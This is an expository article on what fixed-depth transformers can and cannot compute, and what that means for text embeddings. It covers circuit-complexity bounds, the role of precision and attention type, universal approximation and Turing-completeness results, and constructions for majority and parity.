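# What fixed-depth transformers cannot represent, and what this means for learned embeddings

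## What does it mean to say that a transformer cannot express a function?

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) into a sequence of vectors. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and essentially all large language models now use it, as do most systems that produce embeddings. An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, and search engines and classifiers take it as input in place of the text.

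A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, called its depth, whether the input has ten tokens or a hundred thousand. A longer input adds parallel computation within each layer but no sequential steps. Since 2020, researchers have proved that such a network cannot compute some functions, whatever its weights. They call this subject expressivity. The theorems are easy to misread because "transformer" and "cannot" have narrower meanings in them than in ordinary use.

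### The arithmetic of one layer

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a short survey from August 2026, set out the standard definition. Let the input be the tokens w₁, …, wₙ. The network first gives each position i a vector of d numbers, where d is the width of the network:

xᵢ = WE(wᵢ) + PE(i)

WE is a lookup table with one vector per token. Papers often call it a "word embedding", which is different from the embedding of a text. PE, the position encoding, depends only on the token's position.

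Then comes attention. The layer multiplies every vector by three matrices of weights, Q, K and V, which gives each position a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = Q xᵢ,  kᵢ = K xᵢ,  vᵢ = V xᵢ

The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j, divided by the square root of the key's length d′, is the score of j for i:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d′

The softmax function turns the n scores for position i into n positive weights that sum to one, and the output of attention is the average of the values under those weights:

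αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ))

cᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + … + αᵢₙvₙ

In this layer, position i receives information from the rest of the text only through that average. Real layers run several such computations, called attention heads, in parallel and add up the results. Each head has its own matrices.

The layer adds cᵢ to the vector that was already there, yᵢ = xᵢ + cᵢ, and hands the sum to a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately:

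zᵢ = yᵢ + W₂ ReLU(W₁yᵢ + b₁) + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The vectors zᵢ, the hidden states of this layer, are the input to the next one.

Layer normalization completes the picture. It rescales a vector x using the mean μ and the variance σ² of its own d entries:

LN(x) = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here γ and β are weights, multiplied and added entry by entry, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Many proofs leave normalization out, but when it is included, the choice of ε matters. If ε is zero, normalization can stretch an arbitrarily small difference between two entries to full size, whereas a positive ε limits the stretching. In their survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) report constructions that need ε = 0, and add that every implementation they know of uses a positive value.

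### Masks, and how an embedding comes out

Models that generate text, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, use a causal mask. The layer sets the score sᵢⱼ to minus infinity whenever j comes after i, so the softmax weight is zero and each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Encoders such as BERT have no causal mask, so every position can receive information from every other.

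The last layer still outputs n vectors. To get a single vector for the text, a system can take their mean, add a special token (usually written CLS) to the text and keep only the vector at that position, or use the vector at the last token. The last token is the natural choice under a causal mask, because it is the only position that can receive information from the whole text.

The theorems mostly concern networks that accept or reject an input. In the usual set-up, which *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail, a linear function maps the last vector (or the CLS vector) to a single number, and the network accepts the input if the number is positive. This is equivalent to a last-token embedding with a linear downstream head, the small model that uses an embedding to perform a task. So a proof that no transformer of a given kind can compute a yes-or-no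 function also proves that no linear head can compute it from the embeddings of such a transformer.

A theorem that holds for transformers of every fixed depth also applies to mean embeddings. An attention head with equal weights computes the mean of the vectors up to its position, so a slightly wider network with L + 1 layers can compute, at its last position, the mean of an L-layer network's output vectors.

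### Right on every input of every length

A transformer expresses a yes-or-no function of strings, such as whether more than half of a string's bits are ones, if a single setting of its weights gives the right answer on every string of every length. (Papers that treat the function as a set of accepted strings, called a "formal language", say that the transformer recognizes the language.) A given kind of transformer cannot express the function if every setting of the weights gives a wrong answer on at least one string. This definition doesn't specify how many strings go wrong or how long the shortest of them is, so a network could in principle fail to express a function and still answer correctly on every text anyone will ever give it.

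Strobl and colleagues give three reasons for considering inputs of every length, even though any real system has a longest input. First, a maximum length makes every language finite, and a large enough network can store any finite language as a lookup table, so the differences between easy and hard questions disappear. Second, the practical maximum keeps growing. It was 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo when they wrote, and Yang and colleagues soon afterwards mentioned sequence lengths in the millions. Third, some limits seem to show at modest lengths, since transformers failed in experiments to learn parity (whether the number of ones is odd) on strings of 2 to 50 bits. The third reason is weaker than it seems, because a failure to learn can have causes unrelated to expressivity.

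Some theorems relax the requirement of "a single setting of the weights" and allow a family of transformers, one for each input length. With no further restriction, such a family can decide problems that no algorithm can. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) recalls the standard example for circuits, which is to decide, given a string of N ones, whether the N-th computer program in some fixed list eventually halts. A family can do this because each member handles only one length and can have the correct answer built in. Theorems about families therefore require uniformity, meaning that one simple program must be able to write out the member for any given length.

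Expressivity is also separate from learnability, which concerns what training finds. If no setting of the weights computes a function, no amount of data will produce one. But even if such a setting exists, standard training is not guaranteed to find it, as Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Black Box*. For example, in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers to detect whether a given edge occurs in a listed graph, which amounts to finding one item in a list. The networks failed when the training signal was only the final answer, but the task became learnable when the signal covered every edge.

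The same theorem can be called an "upper bound" in one paper and a "lower bound" in another, because the papers bound different quantities. Strobl and colleagues bound the power of transformers, so they call a result about what transformers can do a lower bound and a result about what they cannot do an upper bound. Gan and colleagues bound the size of model that a task requires, so for them a construction that works is an upper bound.

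### A single head that finds the majority

Majority is the earlier question of whether a string of bits contains more ones than zeros. One attention head can decide it, and the construction is short enough to check by hand.

A single attention head can recognize majority, accepting a bit string if more than half its bits are ones. Each position has a vector with two entries, the bit itself and a zero. The matrices Q and K are zero, so all scores are zero and the softmax gives every position the same weight, 1/n. V copies the bit into the second entry, so after attention that entry at the last position holds the fraction of ones in the string. The read-out subtracts 1/2 and accepts if the result is positive. For 10110, each weight is 1/5, the average is 3/5, and 3/5 − 1/2 = 0.1, so the head accepts. The construction needs no feed-forward network or position encoding, and the same weights work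 at every length. A causal mask changes nothing, because the last position still receives all n bits. Strobl and colleagues trace the result that transformers recognize majority to Pérez, Marinković and Barceló in 2019, and its version for plain encoders to Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith in 2022.

The example also shows how much depends on the assumptions, beginning with what counts as a right answer. When the vote is close, the result is close to zero. With 51 ones among 101 bits, the average exceeds one half by 1/202, or about 0.005. If the read-out multiplies this by 100 and converts it to a probability with the usual sigmoid function, the correct answer gets a probability of 0.62. With 5,001 ones among 10,001 bits, the probability is 0.501. The ordinary definition requires only that the answer be on the right side of one half, and it is at every length. Some authors also require the confidence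 to stay above a set level as inputs grow. This head fails that standard, though layer normalization with ε = 0 could fix this by stretching the small difference.

What a transformer can express also depends on the kind of attention. Softmax gives soft attention, in which every position receives some weight. Many proofs replace it with hard attention, which puts weight only on the highest-scoring positions. One version, average-hard attention, splits the weight equally among all positions that tie for the highest score. In the majority construction all n positions tie, so the average is unchanged and the head still works. The other version, unique-hard attention, selects just one of the tied positions. If it selects the leftmost, the head outputs only the first bit of the string. No choice of scores fixes this, and neither do more layers or heads, for a reason that requires the circuit classes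 described later.

Precision, the number of bits in each number inside the network, matters just as much. Suppose the network keeps 16 bits after the binary point and a head attends equally to n tokens. Each attention weight should be 1/n, which rounds to zero once n passes 131,072. On longer inputs, every weight is zero and the head gives the same output for every string. This is why many theorems let the precision grow with the logarithm of the input length. That growth is slow, since about 20 bits are enough to tell a million positions apart. Real hardware uses a constant number of bits, but a 32-bit number has more than log₂ n bits for any input under four billion tokens. At realistic lengths, a 32-bit model therefore looks more like a model with logarithmic precision than one with constant precision. The case is less clear for models that run in 16 or 8 bits.

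Even the order of the additions can matter. Strobl and colleagues listed as an open problem whether a network that rounds after each addition has the same power as one that rounds only the final sum. In *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) study this question for masked, finite-precision transformers without position encodings. They find that rounding and evaluation order change what information attention retains about the earlier part of the text. Ordinary left-to-right floating-point addition supports richer memory than the other versions of attention they compare it with, so some of what a transformer can compute may come from its rounding errors.

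The remaining choices matter less for majority than for other questions. Without a mask or position encodings, a network has no information about order, so it cannot distinguish 01 from 10. With a mask and unique-hard attention but still no position encodings, it can express facts about order but cannot determine whether a string of identical symbols has even length. Adding an encoding that alternates between −1 and +1 makes the answer available at the last position before the first layer. Width can also make a theorem trivial. If the width d may grow in proportion to the input length, attention can gather the whole text at one position and a feed-forward network of whatever size is needed can compute the rest, so depth no longer limits what the network can express.

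Two papers that seem to contradict each other have therefore often proved results about different formal models of the transformer. Altabaa and colleagues collected seven general theories of what transformers can do and applied each to a common set of tasks. Majority is hard under three of the theories and easy under the other four, and the three all assume hard attention. In their experiments, small transformers trained on strings of up to 32 bits still solved majority at 256 bits, which counts against the hard-attention theories as descriptions of real networks. "Solved" here means scoring above 90 per cent on a scale where guessing earns zero, a much weaker standard than being right on every string. Five pretrained language models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, got the same task right only at short lengths, and none solved it at 128 bits. A single attention head is enough to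 compute majority, so limited expressivity cannot explain their failure. The paper suggests tokenization, training data and the training recipe as possible causes.

### Three classes of circuits

Researchers describe what a whole class of transformers can compute by comparing it with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. The input bits enter at one end, each gate computes a simple function of the bits it receives, and one gate produces the output. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a function on strings of all lengths needs a family of circuits, one for each input length, with the same uniformity condition as before. The comparison is natural because depth in both circuits and transformers is the number of steps that must happen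 one after another, however much happens in parallel.

AC0 is the class of functions that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute, where each gate may have any number of inputs and the circuit's size grows at most polynomially with the input length. For example, a circuit can check whether a string of any length contains two ones in a row by using one AND gate for each neighbouring pair and a single OR gate over all of them, which gives it a depth of two. Majority, which checks whether more than half the bits are ones, is not in AC0. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that constant-depth circuits of these gates can compute it only if their size grows faster than any polynomial.

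TC0 adds majority gates, which output one if at least half of their inputs are ones. The class contains majority itself and, less obviously, multiplying two integers and sorting a list.

In NC1, circuit depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate has at most two inputs. One problem in NC1 is a shell game with five cups. The input is a list of shuffles, and the question is whether they return every cup to its starting position. A circuit can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 shuffles take ten rounds. This is a form of state tracking, which means following a system through a sequence of updates. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) connects state tracking with practical abilities such as following the characters in a story or executing code. David Barrington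 proved in 1989 that the five-cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC1.

Each class contains the one before it. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0 because majority is in TC0 but not in AC0. Almost everyone expects TC0 to be strictly smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it, so any claim that transformers cannot follow the cups because they lie in TC0 depends on that unproven assumption.

Kolaitis and Sengupta summarize where the main kinds of fixed-depth transformer fall when they answer directly, with no intermediate tokens:

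| Attention | Precision | Everything the transformer can express lies in |
|---|---|---|
| unique-hard | arbitrary fractions | AC0 |
| average-hard or soft | constant | AC0 |
| average-hard or soft | logarithmic in input length | TC0 |

No choice of scores lets a transformer with unique-hard attention compute majority, because such transformers can compute only functions in AC0, and majority is not in AC0.

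The entries in the table are upper bounds. A kind of transformer that lies in TC0 may not be able to compute everything in TC0, and unique-hard transformers are known to miss some functions in AC0. When Strobl and colleagues surveyed the field, soft attention was the least understood case, somewhere between AC0 and TC0, and they asked which of the many modelling choices mattered. Svete and colleagues have since answered this exactly for transformers whose input includes a polynomial number of blank filler tokens. If width times precision grows at least as fast as log n, these transformers compute exactly AC0 with constant precision and exactly TC0 with logarithmic precision. Under that condition, neither the network's width nor the choice between soft and average-hard attention changes the class. Embedding models ordinarily run without such filler, so TC0 remains an upper bound for them and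 their exact class is unknown.

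## How can transformers be universal approximators and still have limits?

Two well-known theorems about what transformers can do are consistent with the circuit bounds because they allow resources that the bounds do not. The first shows that transformers are universal approximators: if the network can grow with the input, it can approximate any continuous function of a sequence as closely as desired. The second shows that transformers with unbounded precision are Turing complete, meaning they can carry out any algorithm, if they can also produce intermediate outputs.

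### A new network for every length

Chulhee Yun and colleagues proved the approximation theorem in 2020. Fix an input length n and a width d, so that an input X is a table of n × d real numbers. Let f be any continuous function from a closed, bounded region of such tables to tables of the same size. Then for every exponent r with 1 ≤ r < ∞ and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a transformer g with position encodings such that

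(∫ ‖f(X) − g(X)‖ʳ dX)^(1/r) ≤ ε

The integral runs over the whole region, so the theorem bounds a kind of average error, and g may still be far from f on a small part of it. Without position encodings, the same result holds for functions where reordering the input vectors reorders the outputs in the same way.

The construction relies on depth, using many layers that each have two attention heads with one output number per head and a feed-forward network of four hidden units. Early layers round the input to a grid with spacing δ, which has to be small if ε is small. Attention layers then compute, at each position, a number that identifies both the token there and the whole rounded input. The remaining layers map each of these numbers to the right output, so the network is in effect a lookup table. On the unit cube the grid has (1/δ)^(dn) cells, and the number of layers grows in proportion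 to n(1/δ)^(dn). For ten tokens of one number each and a spacing of 0.1, that is on the order of a hundred billion layers.

So Yun's theorem guarantees a network for each function and each length, and the network can differ from one length to the next. Expressing a function, in the sense used for fixed-depth transformers, requires a single network that is correct at all lengths. A proof that no fixed-depth transformer expresses some function rules out only that single network, so it doesn't contradict Yun's theorem.

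A counting argument shows that, at finite precision, the total number of bits in a network's weights must grow with input length if the architecture is to express every function. There are 2^(2ⁿ) yes-or-no functions on strings of n bits, but an architecture with k weights of p bits each has at most 2^(kp) settings. It therefore needs kp ≥ 2ⁿ to express them all. Seventy billion 16-bit weights contain about 1.1 trillion bits, so an architecture of that size cannot express some functions of 41-bit strings.

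### Simulating a computer one output at a time

A Turing machine is an idealized computer with a finite table of rules and an endless tape. At each step it reads the symbol under its head, writes a new one and moves the head one cell left or right. Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021), in *Attention is Turing Complete*, construct for every Turing machine a transformer that accepts the same strings. The transformer has one encoder layer, which processes the input, and three decoder layers, which produce a sequence of outputs and take each one back as input. Its width is 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11, where |Q| is the number of the machine's states and |Σ| the number of its symbols.

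None of these sizes depends on the input, so one network handles every length. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the proof among results for bounded lengths, but the theorem has no such bound. The order of the quantifiers therefore doesn't remove the conflict here, but two assumptions in the proof do.

The proof first assumes that the network may produce intermediate outputs. The decoder outputs one vector for each step of the machine, containing the machine's state and the symbol under its head. To get the next vector, the network applies the rule table, adds up all moves so far to find the head's position, and looks up what the machine last wrote there. If the head starts at cell 0 and moves right, right, left, left and right, the moves add up to 1, so the head is at cell 1.

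Attention performs the lookup. In the version that Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers and Turing Machines*, use for teaching, suppose the head is at cell h at step i, and an earlier entry j records a visit to cell a. The score of that entry is

−a² + 2ha + j / (2(i + 1))

The sum of the first two terms is largest when a = h, and is at least 1 lower for any other cell. The last term never exceeds 1/2, so it cannot give a wrong cell the highest score, but among several visits to the right cell it gives the most recent one the highest score.

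The network simulates one step per output, so a run of a million steps takes a million outputs. As Chiang and colleagues point out, the simulation fails if the network must answer immediately. An ordinary embedding model produces its vector in one pass, so the theorem does not apply to it. Chain of thought, in which a language model writes tokens and reads them back before answering, is the practical counterpart of the intermediate outputs.

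The proof also assumes unbounded precision, which it needs to keep attention scores distinct. Two visits to the same cell can be just two steps apart, and then their scores differ by only 1/(i + 1). A network that keeps 16 bits after the binary point can round both scores to the same number once i passes about 65,000, so attention no longer singles out the latest symbol. More bits postpone the problem, but a Turing machine may run for any number of steps. Other proofs need even more precision. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the proof by Bhattamishra and colleagues stores the machine's configuration in the digits of a hidden state, so the number of bits grows in proportion to the tape the machine uses.

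*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019), which gave the first version of the theorem, also argues that it fails at fixed precision. The paper shows that without position encodings, its transformer gives the same output for any two strings with the same proportions of each symbol. It cannot distinguish aabb from aaabbb, so it cannot determine whether the number of a's is even. With a fixed number of bits, position encodings can take only finitely many values, so the paper treats them as only enlarging the alphabet, which leaves this limit in place. Qiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a more current design with rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. At fixed precision, the angles eventually repeat and small attention weights round to zero. Qiao and colleagues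 prove that no single model of this kind does arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length, even with chain of thought.

The original proof also used hard attention, but that assumption matters less. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves Turing completeness for soft attention with chain of thought, provided the model has relative position encodings, which depend on the distance between two tokens.

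### What infinite precision buys

The counting argument stops working if weights can be exact real numbers instead of rounded ones, because even one such weight has infinitely many settings. In 2022 Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith argued that a transformer with exact fractions can decide any language. Their construction packs the whole string into one number, then uses a feed-forward network to determine whether to accept it.

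*VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) shows that this fails when the feed-forward network has a fixed size. The paper covers ordinary soft-attention transformers with any fixed number of layers and exact real arithmetic. Its main bound holds regardless of the masking, the position encodings and the placement of layer normalization, provided that normalization uses a positive ε.

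With exact numbers, a transformer can decide some questions that no algorithm can. The attention head for majority compares the fraction of ones in a string with 1/2. If we replace 1/2 with Chaitin's constant Ω, the probability that a certain universal Turing machine halts on random input, the head decides whether the fraction of ones lies below Ω. No algorithm can compute Ω to arbitrary accuracy, so none can decide this for every string. The head goes beyond Turing machines only because someone has already put an uncomputable number into its weights.

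To find limits that hold even with such weights, Dooley and colleagues use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of yes-or-no functions. A family shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some function in the family produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters. For example, the rules "accept x if x > t", one for each real number t, shatter any single point but no pair of points, since no threshold accepts the smaller and rejects the larger. Their VC dimension is therefore 1, even though t can take infinitely many values.

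The family here is the set of all functions on inputs of length n that one transformer architecture can compute with different weights. Dooley and colleagues prove that this family's VC dimension is O(n⁴), meaning that for large n it is at most n⁴ times a constant that depends on the architecture.

For a given set of inputs, the proof divides the space of all weight settings into regions, separated by surfaces, within which all the answers stay the same. Shattering V inputs takes 2^V patterns of answers, so there must be at least 2^V regions. To bound the number of regions, the proof splits each ReLU into its two cases and rewrites divisions and square roots as extra equations, which leaves equations built from polynomials and exponentials. A 1991 theorem by Askold Khovanskii bounds the number of separate pieces in the solutions of such equations. The logarithm of his bound grows with the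 square of the number of exponentials. Attention has one exponential for each pair of positions, or about n² in total, so the logarithm grows as n⁴.

If a collection of functions has a larger VC dimension than an architecture, the architecture cannot compute all of them. A function is symmetric if it depends only on how often each symbol occurs. Over p symbols, a string of length n has C(n + p − 1, p − 1) possible combinations of counts. If we take one string for each combination, symmetric functions can label these strings in every possible way, so they shatter the set. With six symbols, the set has C(n + 5, 5) members, which grows like n⁵/120 and eventually exceeds any constant times n⁴. So for long enough inputs, every architecture fails to compute some symmetric function over six symbols. We can also construct a single function that no architecture computes by listing the architectures,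 giving each its own long enough input length, and defining the function at that length to be a symmetric function that the architecture cannot compute.

This holds even if the weights and position encodings change with the input length, as long as the architecture stays the same. It doesn't conflict with Yun's theorem, because the networks in that theorem gain layers as n grows. But the proof gives no explicit example of a function these transformers can't represent, and the functions it proves exist may be uncomputable. The threshold of six symbols is a product of the proof method. With five symbols, the number of combinations grows like n⁴/24, which the bound is too weak to exclude. Dooley and colleagues show that with two symbols, one set of weights computes every symmetric function if the position encoding can be chosen separately for each function and length.

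They also found an explicit task that exceeds the limit. The first input is a real number x between 0 and 1, and the network must output the k-th binary digit of x, where k depends on the input length n. As x moves from 0 to 1, its third digit takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, so the numbers whose third digit is 1 form four separate intervals. For the k-th digit, there are 2^(k−1) intervals. With its other inputs fixed, a transformer can accept at most 2^(O(n⁴)) separate intervals of x. So if k grows faster than n⁴, the network must fail at all sufficiently large lengths, even though the input contains every digit of x.

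Text models never receive a real number with n⁴ meaningful digits, so this is a limit on the idealized model more than a practical problem. The proof also excludes rounding, even though rounding down can extract digits: the k-th binary digit of x equals ⌊2ᵏx⌋ − 2⌊2^(k−1)x⌋. Dooley and colleagues reply that language models can usually be converted to lower precision without a catastrophic loss of accuracy, so the models don't seem to rely on rounding in this way. That is reasonable evidence about trained models, but it doesn't prove that no choice of weights could make use of rounding.

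### One bit more or less

Between constant and infinite precision, the practical question is how many bits to keep. Engineers often quantize a trained model, which means storing and sometimes computing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. The circuit classes are too coarse to capture the difference between 8 bits and 7. *Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, February 2026) measures that difference for a single layer.

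Their task, equality, is to decide whether two strings of m bits, y and z, are identical. For every p, they prove that a layer with one attention head that outputs one number can do this for m = 2p − 1 with p bits of fixed-point precision, but not with p − 1. For example, comparing 15-bit strings takes eight bits of precision, and seven are too few.

The factor of two arises because the softmax average is a fraction, with numerator Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)vⱼ and denominator Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). In a single layer, the tokens of y affect the result only through their contributions to the numerator and denominator, which are two numbers of p bits each. If 2p is less than m, two different strings y and y′ must produce the same pair of numbers. The layer then gives the same answer when it compares y with y′ as when it compares y′ with itself, and one of those answers is wrong. With p − 1 bits per number and m = 2p −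 1, the pair holds 2p − 2 bits, one fewer than m.

The matching construction uses the numerator to compare the first halves of the strings and the denominator to compare the second halves. It assumes that y, read as a binary number, is never larger than z. It also repeats some bits, adds dummy tokens to keep the sums in range, and lets some mismatches appear as overflow to infinity. The exact one-bit threshold therefore applies to a specially prepared version of the task. For floating-point numbers and softmax attention, a small gap remains between the upper and lower bounds.

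One bit matters relatively less in a wider layer. With H heads that each output d numbers, the same argument limits the strings to H(d + 1)p bits. For a layer in the smaller version of BERT, which has twelve heads that each output 64 numbers, the limit is 780 bits for each bit of precision. At 8 bits of precision, this particular obstacle would arise only for strings longer than 6,240 bits.

Chakrabarti and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on equality, with two heads and d = 4, so that the limit is 10p. At 32 bits, average accuracy was above 99.6 per cent for every string length they tried. They then reduced the precision of the trained models to fixed-point formats, and averaged the accuracy over ten training runs (guessing gives 50 per cent):

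| Precision | Longest strings the bound allows | 15-bit strings | 30-bit strings | 50-bit strings | 100-bit strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 bits | 120 | 99.99% | 99.70% | 97.43% | 94.95% |
| 8 bits | 80 | 100.00% | 98.20% | 99.47% | 94.21% |
| 6 bits | 60 | 86.49% | 85.03% | 88.53% | 71.24% |
| 4 bits | 40 | 72.44% | 64.56% | 74.20% | 58.72% |

Accuracy falls with precision, but it doesn't follow the bound closely. At 8 bits of precision, the bound rules out perfect performance on 100-bit strings, yet the models scored 94 per cent, nearly the same as at 12 bits, where the bound rules out nothing. At 4 bits they scored only 72 per cent on 15-bit strings, which are well within the bound. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 12 to 21 points in many cells, and further training at the reduced precision recovered little. Much of the loss must therefore come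 from damage to the learned weights, or from training that failed to find better ones, rather than from a lack of expressivity.

For the same reason, the theorem supports only part of what Chakrabarti and colleagues draw from it. They suggest that it helps explain why BERT loses accuracy on standard language tests after quantization, since some of those tests ask whether two sentences are paraphrases. But paraphrases are rarely identical strings, and BERT has many layers. A second layer can combine the comparisons made by the first, and Chakrabarti and colleagues have no similar lower bound for networks with more than one layer.

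## Why does a single token count for less as the input grows?

The weights that an attention head gives to the tokens of a text add up to one, so in a longer text more tokens share the same total. A token keeps a large weight only if its score is far above the rest. If no two scores in a head differ by more than c, a token gets the most weight when its score is c above all n − 1 others, and that weight is

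eᶜ / (eᶜ + n − 1)

If one token's attention score exceeds each of the others by c = 10, softmax gives that token about 96 per cent of the attention weight at 1,000 tokens, 18 per cent at 100,000 and 2 per cent at a million.

The formula matters only if c is bounded. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković et al., 2024) proves that it is for any given network with a finite vocabulary. Such a network has finitely many input vectors, which fit in a bounded region. Averages of these vectors stay within bounds, and a continuous feed-forward network maps a closed, bounded region to another one. After a fixed number of layers, the queries, keys and their dot products are therefore still bounded, so every attention weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The proof doesn't cover position encodings that grow without limit, which can be used to avoid this problem.

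To see how large c is in practice, Veličković and colleagues ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through two of Google's open Gemma models and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in each head. The average gap was 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. With a gap of 5.7, a head can give at most 7 per cent of its weight to any one of 4,000 tokens, so dilution affects typical heads even at everyday lengths. It hardly limits the sharpest head, whose gap of 32.7 is enough to put nearly all the weight on one token among a billion.

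The head that computes majority gives each of the n tokens a weight of 1/n and works at any input length, so small weights are not a problem in themselves. They become a problem when the answer depends on one particular token, or when changing any single token changes the answer.

### What one changed symbol can do

Parity, or whether a bit string has an odd number of ones, is the extreme case because flipping any bit changes the answer. Hahn (2019) used parity in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* to prove the first limits on transformers, with separate arguments for soft and hard attention.

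Suppose we change the symbol at position i in an input of length n to a transformer with soft attention. Before the first layer, only the vector at i is different. Every other position gives i a weight of at most a constant divided by n, so its average changes by O(1/n). The feed-forward network can enlarge this change only by a bounded factor. In the next layer, every other position again gives i a weight of O(1/n), and the changes at the remaining positions are themselves O(1/n), so its average still changes by O(1/n). Each layer makes the constant larger, but the number of layers is fixed. The vector at the last position therefore changes by O(1/n), unless the changed symbol is the last one.

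Flipping any bit of a string changes whether its number of ones is odd or even. The network must therefore put the outputs for the original and flipped strings on opposite sides of its threshold. These outputs differ by only O(1/n), so both must be within O(1/n) of the threshold. The network can still classify every string correctly, but its confidence falls towards 50 per cent as the input grows.

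Hahn expresses this as cross-entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is 0 bits if the model is certain of the right answer and 1 bit if it gives both answers equal probability. A random process writes zeros and ones, and can stop only when the number of ones so far is even. The transformer predicts the next symbol. As the strings get longer, its cross-entropy approaches that of a predictor that uses only the overall frequency of each symbol. For strings of nested round and square brackets, the transformer's cross-entropy stays above the lowest possible value by at least a fixed amount.

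This argument limits how confident a transformer can be in its answers, but it doesn't settle whether those answers can always be correct. Hahn points out that proving soft-attention transformers can't evaluate logical formulas with perfect accuracy would also prove the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1.

For unique-hard attention, he did prove a limit on accuracy. For any such transformer and a small share of the input, say 10 per cent, there is a way to set that share of the bits in any long enough input so that the output depends on at most c of the others, where c does not grow with the length.

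The proof starts at the first layer and works up. For each head in that layer, we rank the positions by the highest score each could reach if its bit had the right value. If we fix a bit near the top of the ranking to that value, the head can select only that position or one of the few above it. A probabilistic argument shows that fixing a small share of the bits is enough to do this for every head at every position. Each output of the first layer then depends on a bounded number of bits, so we can treat that layer as part of the input and repeat the procedure on the next one. After the last layer, most of the bits we haven't fixed have no effect on the output, so flipping one of them leaves the answer the same even though the parity changes.

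The same argument gives a second proof that unique-hard attention can't compute majority, because setting 10 per cent of the bits can't determine which value is in the majority. The argument doesn't rule out checking whether a string contains a zero, because setting a single bit to zero determines the answer.

Hahn was cautious about what the theorems imply for real systems, because more layers, more heads or larger weights can keep a transformer correct on inputs up to any fixed maximum length.

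### Transformers that compute parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer with soft attention that computes parity with perfect accuracy at every length. It reads the answer from a CLS token at position 0. Let k be the number of ones and n the number of tokens, including CLS. The encoding of position i contains i/n and a number that alternates between +1 and −1.

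In the first layer, a head with equal attention weights gives every position the values k/n and 1/n, where k is the number of ones in the input and n is its length. The feed-forward network then combines three ReLU units to produce a number that is 1/n at position k and zero everywhere else. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more to even positions. Each head averages this number across positions, and the network subtracts the second head's average from the first's. The result is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

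When n is even, the result is plus or minus 2 tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly the two heads favour their positions. For 10110, n is 6 and k is 3. With c = 1, the result is +0.042, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability of 0.511 for "odd". At n = 1,000, the correct answer gets a probability of about 0.5000004. Chiang and Cholak's implementation classified every sampled string correctly, at lengths up to 1,000, but its cross-entropy quickly approached 1 bit as length increased.

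Chiang and Cholak then restored the confidence with layer normalization. An extra layer puts the result s and its negative −s into a vector whose other entries are zero. With ε = 0, normalization rescales this vector to the same size however small s is, so only the sign of s matters, and the confidence can be arbitrarily high at every length. Hahn's argument doesn't apply because it depends on a limit to the factor by which each step can enlarge differences. A positive ε brings back that limit, which is about 316 for normalization at ε = 10⁻⁵. In Chiang and Cholak's tests, layer normalization with a positive ε improved the cross-entropy, but the cross-entropy still got worse with length.

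The other weak point is the encoding i/n, which has to change whenever the input length does. A model with a causal mask doesn't even have access to n at earlier positions. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed this dependence with a third layer. Their network gives each one a weight proportional to 1 and each zero a weight proportional to α/n, for a small constant α. The average of the bits is then

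1 / (1 + α/k − α/n)

This number identifies k. The last layer uses it to put nearly all its weight on position k, where the alternating encoding shows whether k is odd. The proof relies on a position encoding chosen to make the scores large enough, and gives no bound on how fast that encoding must grow. The proof also requires every position to receive information from all the others.

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, September 2026) gives a construction without these drawbacks, but it requires a fourth layer. The table compares the constructions.

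| Construction | Layers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | a position encoding that depends on the input length |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 | hard attention, and normalization with ε = 0 |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer | 3 | no causal mask, and a position encoding with no known limit on its growth |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | a position encoding that grows polynomially |

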